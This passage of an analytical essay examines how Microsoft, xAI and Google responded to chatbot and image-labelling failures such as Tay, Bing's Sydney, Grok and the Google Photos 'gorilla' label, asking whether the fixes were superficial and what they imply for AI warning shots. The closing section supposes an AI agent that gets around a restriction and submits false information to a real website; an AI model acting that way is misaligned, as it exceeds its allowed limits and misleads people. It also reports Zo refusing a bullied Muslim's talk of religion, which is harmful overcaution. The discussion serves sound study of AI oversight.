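Zo's block list is Microsoft's most visible change after Tay, but its executives also pointed to changes in how the company designs and tests AI. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said at the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh* that the episode had "really influenced our design principles". Shepherd's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO* reported him as saying that Microsoft had to be able to foresee such attacks and was working on how to test its AI and keep it under control. In 2019 Diana Kelley, a senior Microsoft cybersecurity executive, called learning from Tay "a really important part" of expanding the development team's knowledge.

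In these remarks, neither executive named a specific rule or test that resulted from Tay, but Microsoft did introduce several safeguards in the following years. It set up an internal advisory committee on AI ethics, known as Aether, in 2017, and a team that attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses in 2018. In November 2018 it published ten guidelines for chatbot developers, including advice to guard against misuse and respect cultural norms. It added an Office of Responsible AI in 2019.

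The guideline on misuse seems to draw on the experience with Tay, and the attack team does roughly what Nadella said was needed. But Microsoft said the guidelines came from its wider work on responsible AI and from conversations with customers. By 2018 it was selling many AI products and had many other reasons to set up committees and test for attacks. Nadella's statements are therefore the evidence that Tay influenced the company's design principles and testing, while Tay's influence on the review bodies is a reasonable guess.

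### Bing in 2023 and Grok in 2025

Microsoft's next famous chatbot failure was Sydney, the Bing persona, which in February 2023 threatened some users and declared its love to one. Microsoft had tested Bing before the launch, but wrote in a blog post a week after the launch that it hadn't fully envisioned people using it for general entertainment. It also said that chats of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or lead it to respond in a tone Microsoft hadn't intended. On February 17, the company limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day.

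A chatbot like Bing bases each reply on the conversation so far, so the user's influence over its replies grows as the exchange gets longer. The limit was a patch that cut this process short without changing the model. It had little effect on most users, since Microsoft's figures showed that most people found their answers within five turns. Four days later the company raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, and it kept raising them over the following months. Unlike with Tay, Microsoft had given a specific reason for the failure and kept the product running.

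The later case closest to Tay is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X (formerly Twitter). On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI said that day that it was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it. On July 12 it apologised and said a software update had brought back old instructions, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok answered extremist posts with extremist replies. The update had been live for 16 hours, about as long as Tay was.

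xAI said that it had removed the old code, restructured the system and would publish the new instructions. That is far more than Microsoft ever disclosed about Tay, and it gave outsiders something to check. xAI also maintained that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. This is only partly convincing, because the instructions didn't mention Hitler, and the model must have supplied the praise.

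By then xAI had released its next model, Grok 4, on July 9, the day after the posts. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about its predecessor's posts, and answered "Hitler". Within a week of the release, xAI had to change the instructions again.

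## Were these superficial fixes? The critics and the defence

Google's fix has worked in one respect, since there appear to be no later reports of Google Photos calling a person a gorilla. By contrast, xAI had to correct Grok twice in about a week. Critics call Google's fix superficial because it hides the fault without addressing the cause. Only some of the scholars who have written about Google Photos or Tay make this complaint. The others mostly object to how the companies designed, tested and released their products.

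### Critics of Google's fix

Abeba Birhane, a researcher who studies the data used to train AI, wrote in a May 2023 tweet that Google and Apple had "simply removed" gorillas and other primates from their categories rather than "address the root cause of the problem" (reproduced in Business 2 Community, 2023).

The tweet doesn't specify the root cause, but Birhane's research suggests one. Birhane co-wrote *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, which compared two collections of captioned pictures from the web, one of 400 million items and one of 2 billion, and the image models trained on them. The rate of hateful content in the captions was nearly 12 percent higher in the larger collection. Models trained on that collection were half as likely to match a photograph of a face with "human being" rather than with one of seven offensive categories, and five times as likely to choose "criminal"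 for Black men's faces. If careless data collection is the cause, adding more data of the same kind could make the fault worse.

These were open models, though, and Google's may differ. Birhane's tweet also goes beyond the public evidence, because nobody outside Google knows whether the company repaired the network as well as blocking the label.

The New York Times extends the charge to the whole industry, presenting Google's block and Microsoft's limits on Bing as examples of a common approach, "to wall off technology features that malfunction rather than fixing them". Two examples are weak evidence that the approach is common. The phrase "rather than fixing them" also conflicts with the newspaper's own report that Google worked behind the scenes to improve the technology. Google certainly blocked the feature, but it may also have fixed some of the fault.

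Benjamin's *Race after Technology* (2019) makes a different criticism. The book discusses both Google Photos and Tay, as a review in *Times Higher Education* notes, but its main passages on the "gorilla" label are about the insult's origin and don't discuss Google's removal of the label. The linguist John McWhorter had argued that machines can't be racist because they have no intentions, and that nobody at Google had "giggled" while programming the software to mislabel Black people. Benjamin replies that racism doesn't require intent, and that people who could design a system differently but choose "business as usual" perpetuate racism whatever they feel.

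Benjamin also writes that "the road to inequity is paved with technical fixes". She is mainly criticising technology that people promote as a cure for social problems, such as software that supposedly makes unbiased decisions. The criticism does not fit Google's block well, because Google never promoted removing the label as a cure for anything.

A closer parallel is Benjamin's account of colour film. For decades Kodak standardised exposure with a picture of a white woman, so dark skin came out underexposed. Photographers could add light for a Black child sitting alone, but this didn't work when Black and white children sat together for a school photograph. Black parents complained, but according to Benjamin the industry took full notice only when makers of chocolate and wooden furniture complained that photographs showed their products poorly. Extra light had only worked around the fault,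 and the film itself wasn't improved until commercially important customers wanted it. Few users of Google Photos need to find gorillas, so Google has had little commercial reason to go beyond its block.

### Critics of Tay

Miller and colleagues attribute the failures of Google Photos and Tay to the same problem, software that keeps changing in response to the people who use it. They argue that developers can't know how such software will behave and should therefore expect bad surprises and guard against them before release. They call taking Tay offline "reactive, not proactive", and think staff should at least have monitored it closely enough in its first 24 hours to stop offensive posts from becoming public. They also want something like the review boards that approve university experiments on people.

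Miller and colleagues criticise the launch, but they don't call Microsoft's fix superficial. They ask for more filtering, more testing and longer lead times. Their argument fits Tay better than Google Photos. They describe Photos as learning from its users, but the former employees and Zunger, who disagree about much else, both discuss the data Google used to train the network.

Some critics wanted Microsoft to filter Tay's responses sooner. Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst quoted by MIT Technology Review, said that Tay should have had filters from the start, so that it would refuse to respond to words such as "Holocaust" or answer them with a canned line. He also thought Microsoft should have prevented Tay from repeating comments.

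Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018), in *Let's Talk About Race*, explain why such filters disappoint. A simple block list rejects any message that contains a forbidden string of letters. One common ethnic slur consists of the first four letters of "Pakistan", so a list that catches the slur also blocks messages that name the country. The creator of one public block list said he was willing to lose a few words like this if it kept abuse out. Schlesinger and colleagues reply that this makes a whole country and its diaspora invisible.

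"Let's Talk About Race" calls the removal of words "at best, a partial solution" that masks the deeper roots of hate speech. Of the scholarly work that discusses Tay, it comes closest to calling the fixes superficial, although its criticism is of block lists in general. One of its authors worked at Microsoft Research, and the paper reproduces a conversation with Tay's successor, Zo. It proposes repairing chatbots through training data that includes many kinds of conversation about race, programs that take context into account, and joint research into how learned models reach their answers. Chatbots have since become far better at using context, but Grok praised Hitler despite this improvement.

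Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, ask who was responsible for Tay's behaviour. They read 1,000 tweets about the bot, each from a different user, and found two main reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim of human nastiness, while others saw it as a threat and a sign that technology was out of control. Neff and Nagy find neither view satisfactory and argue that the bot's design and its users produced the behaviour together, in what they call "symbiotic agency". They argue that the setting mattered too, because XiaoIce, which they believe ran on similar code, behaved much better on Chinese social networks.

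They do not judge the fix. But if Twitter was part of the cause, as they argue, then launching Zo in private chats was more than a patch, because Microsoft was changing part of the cause.

Microsoft also got some credit for its response. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, Bryson (2016) wrote that the company should have known better but "took ownership of their mistake", unlike a researcher who denied responsibility for what his own Twitter bots did.

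### The case for removing the label

A Google spokesman defended the block to The New York Times, saying the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, made the same argument after leaving the company. She supported removing the label "at least for a while", because people seldom need to label a gorilla and a mistake would perpetuate a harmful stereotype. She didn't say how long that should be, and by then the block had lasted eight years and had spread to other primates.

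Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, suspected a different motive. He speculated that Google and Apple might now be able to tell primates from people but feared that another mistake would damage their reputations. If he is right, Google may have fixed the network and kept the block anyway.

The newspaper found some support for this in Google Lens, which searches the web by image. Lens suggested a likely breed for a dog, but it didn't name a gorilla, chimpanzee, baboon or orangutan. It did bring up pictures of other gorillas for the gorilla, so Google could evidently match the animal and was withholding the word. As with Cloud Vision, though, this doesn't show that the software had stopped mistaking people for gorillas.

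The same mistake would harm both Black people and Google's reputation, so it is hard to separate these two motives for the block. But they would lead to different decisions about openness. A company worried only about harm to users could keep the block and publish its network's error rate, but concern for its reputation would make it prefer silence, since any rate above zero could attract bad press.

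Blocking a label can also cause harm. Katzman and colleagues point out that developers may remove labels connected with a group's identity to stop the system applying them insultingly, but that this can erase the group. For example, a system that has labels for Christian objects but none for a menorah erases Judaism. The researchers think the right choice depends partly on how the system is used. A social media company might remove a risky label, while developers of a system that describes pictures for blind people might decide that leaving a group out is worse than an occasional wrong label.

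This conflict hardly applies to "gorilla". The animal is not part of Black identity, and the association is an insult imposed by racists, so removing the word erases nobody. It mainly disadvantages people with pictures of apes, including blind users who would get a poorer description. The conflict would arise if Google had also removed labels for Black people, which is one possible reading of WIRED's searches. It certainly arises with chatbots. Because of Microsoft's block list, Zo refused to talk about religion with a bullied Muslim, whom the list should have protected.

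### How rare would the error have to be?

Mitchell also said that because billions of people use Google's services, a glitch that happens to one user in a billion will still come to light, and "it only takes one mistake to have massive social ramifications".

A rough calculation shows how demanding that is. Selier (2024), in *Ask Photos*, a Google announcement, reported that users uploaded more than 6 billion photos a day. Suppose that a tenth of these show somebody whom the network might mislabel, and that it makes the mistake in one such photo per billion. The expected number of false positives is then:

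6 billion × 0.1 × 365 ÷ 1 billion ≈ 219 a year

The tenth and the error rate are invented, and Google's real figures could be very different. At one error per million, the total would be 219,000 a year. Most of these errors would never become public, because the photo's owner would have to notice the label and post it, but a single public error was enough to cause the 2015 controversy.

It is even harder to show that the rate is this low. If the true error rate is p, the chance of testing n photos without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below p, Google would need to test enough photos to bring that chance down to 5 percent, which is about 3/p. For a rate of one in a billion, it would need about 3 billion test photos of people at risk of being mislabelled, with no errors. If one error turned up, it would need about 4.7 billion in total.

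The test photos would also have to resemble the ones people upload, with bad lighting and odd angles. Software could process them, and staff would only need to check the few that got the label. But Google would have to obtain billions of suitable photos with permission, and its much smaller effort to collect face scans in 2019 had already gone badly wrong.

This is a strong argument for the block. Even after a thorough repair, Google could hardly have proved that the error was rare enough, so the fact that it kept the block is poor evidence that it never attempted a repair. But the argument doesn't justify Google's silence. A test on about 3 million photos with no errors would have shown an error rate below one in a million, and Google could have published such a result while keeping the block.

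### Less drastic options

The narrower patch, hiding "gorilla" only in photos of people, would be easier to test if a separate program detected the people. Suppose the network wrongly applies the label to one at-risk photo in a million, and the person detector misses one person in a thousand. If the two errors are independent, both happen in one photo per billion. Google could then check the first rate with about 3 million photos and the second with about 3,000, instead of testing 3 billion.

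But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a dark, blurred photo that leads one program to mistake a person for an ape may well cause the other to miss the person too. If the detector missed the person in a tenth of the mislabelled photos, the combined rate would be one in 10 million, or about 21,900 errors a year. The rule would also hide a real gorilla whenever a zoo visitor was in the frame.

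Google had other ways to reduce the number of people who would see a mistake. The 2015 app automatically grouped Alciné's photos under "Gorillas". Google could have stopped creating such groups and shown apes only to users who searched for them. It could also have let users add the label by hand, or copied Lens by showing similar pictures without naming the animal. Each option would restore some of the feature's usefulness, along with some of the risk or inconvenience. A complete block is defensible for a search that few people make, but Google has never publicly explained why it chose one over these alternatives.

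### From these cases to a warning shot

Even if both companies had only patched their products, two cases wouldn't show how companies in general respond to a warning shot, especially since these two are famous partly because they fit the sceptics' argument. Facebook took a whole feature offline after a very similar error, and Google reportedly fixed the Nest camera before selling it. Tay itself is an awkward example of patching, because Microsoft withdrew it permanently and continued only its wider work on chatbots. To find out how often companies patch a product and carry on, a researcher would have to collect failures without regard to the response, perhaps from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports on such failures, and then classify what each company did.

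The stakes were also low. Both failures were insulting and embarrassed Google and Microsoft, but no one died and no government threatened to shut a product down. A company facing deaths, lawsuits or new laws would have more reason to look for the cause, but it might also have far more money invested in the product, and so more reason to keep it running. It is hard to know which reason would be stronger, and these two cases provide little evidence.

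Deleting a word also took Google almost no effort, and giving Zo a list of forbidden topics took Microsoft little more. This fits the sceptics' argument fairly well, since they expect a warning shot to look like an easily patched bug. But it is little guide to how a company would handle a failure with no easy patch, where it would have to repair the system, withdraw it or openly accept the danger.

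The failures also differed in kind. Blocking words can prevent harm that comes from reading them, but it can't stop a system from doing damage through its actions.

One commenter on *What can we learn from Microsoft’s Tay*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the episode offered no lessons about AI, only about how people react, especially the media. The commenter wrongly believed that Microsoft had used no filter for offensive language. Still, people's reactions are what matter in a warning shot. The outcry over Google Photos and Tay led both companies to apologise within days, but it didn't force either to show outsiders that it had dealt with the cause.

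### A hypothetical failure by an AI agent

Suppose a company testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, finds that the agent got around a restriction and submitted false information to a real website. Little harm results, but the company cuts off internet access for all its internal tests.

The cause would be partly the test set-up, which let the agent reach real websites, and partly the agent's tendency to get around restrictions. Disconnecting the agent would fix the set-up for as long as it stayed disconnected, but it would only be a patch for the tendency, which would remain. The disconnection would also apply to tests in which nothing had gone wrong, so "precaution" is probably the best single description of it.

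Disconnecting the tests from the internet would be a greater sacrifice than deleting a word, because the company's testers could no longer observe how the agent behaves on the live internet. This is also the precaution's main weakness, since it would make the fault harder for the company itself to study, whereas Google could still measure the fault that its block hid from users. If staff were also using the agent for their own work, disconnecting only the tests would leave the risk from that use in place.

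If, before reconnecting the tests, the company trained the agent to stop when it met a restriction and further testing showed that it did, the precaution would have given the company time for a repair. If the company reconnected the same agent with a longer list of forbidden websites, that would be patch-and-proceed.
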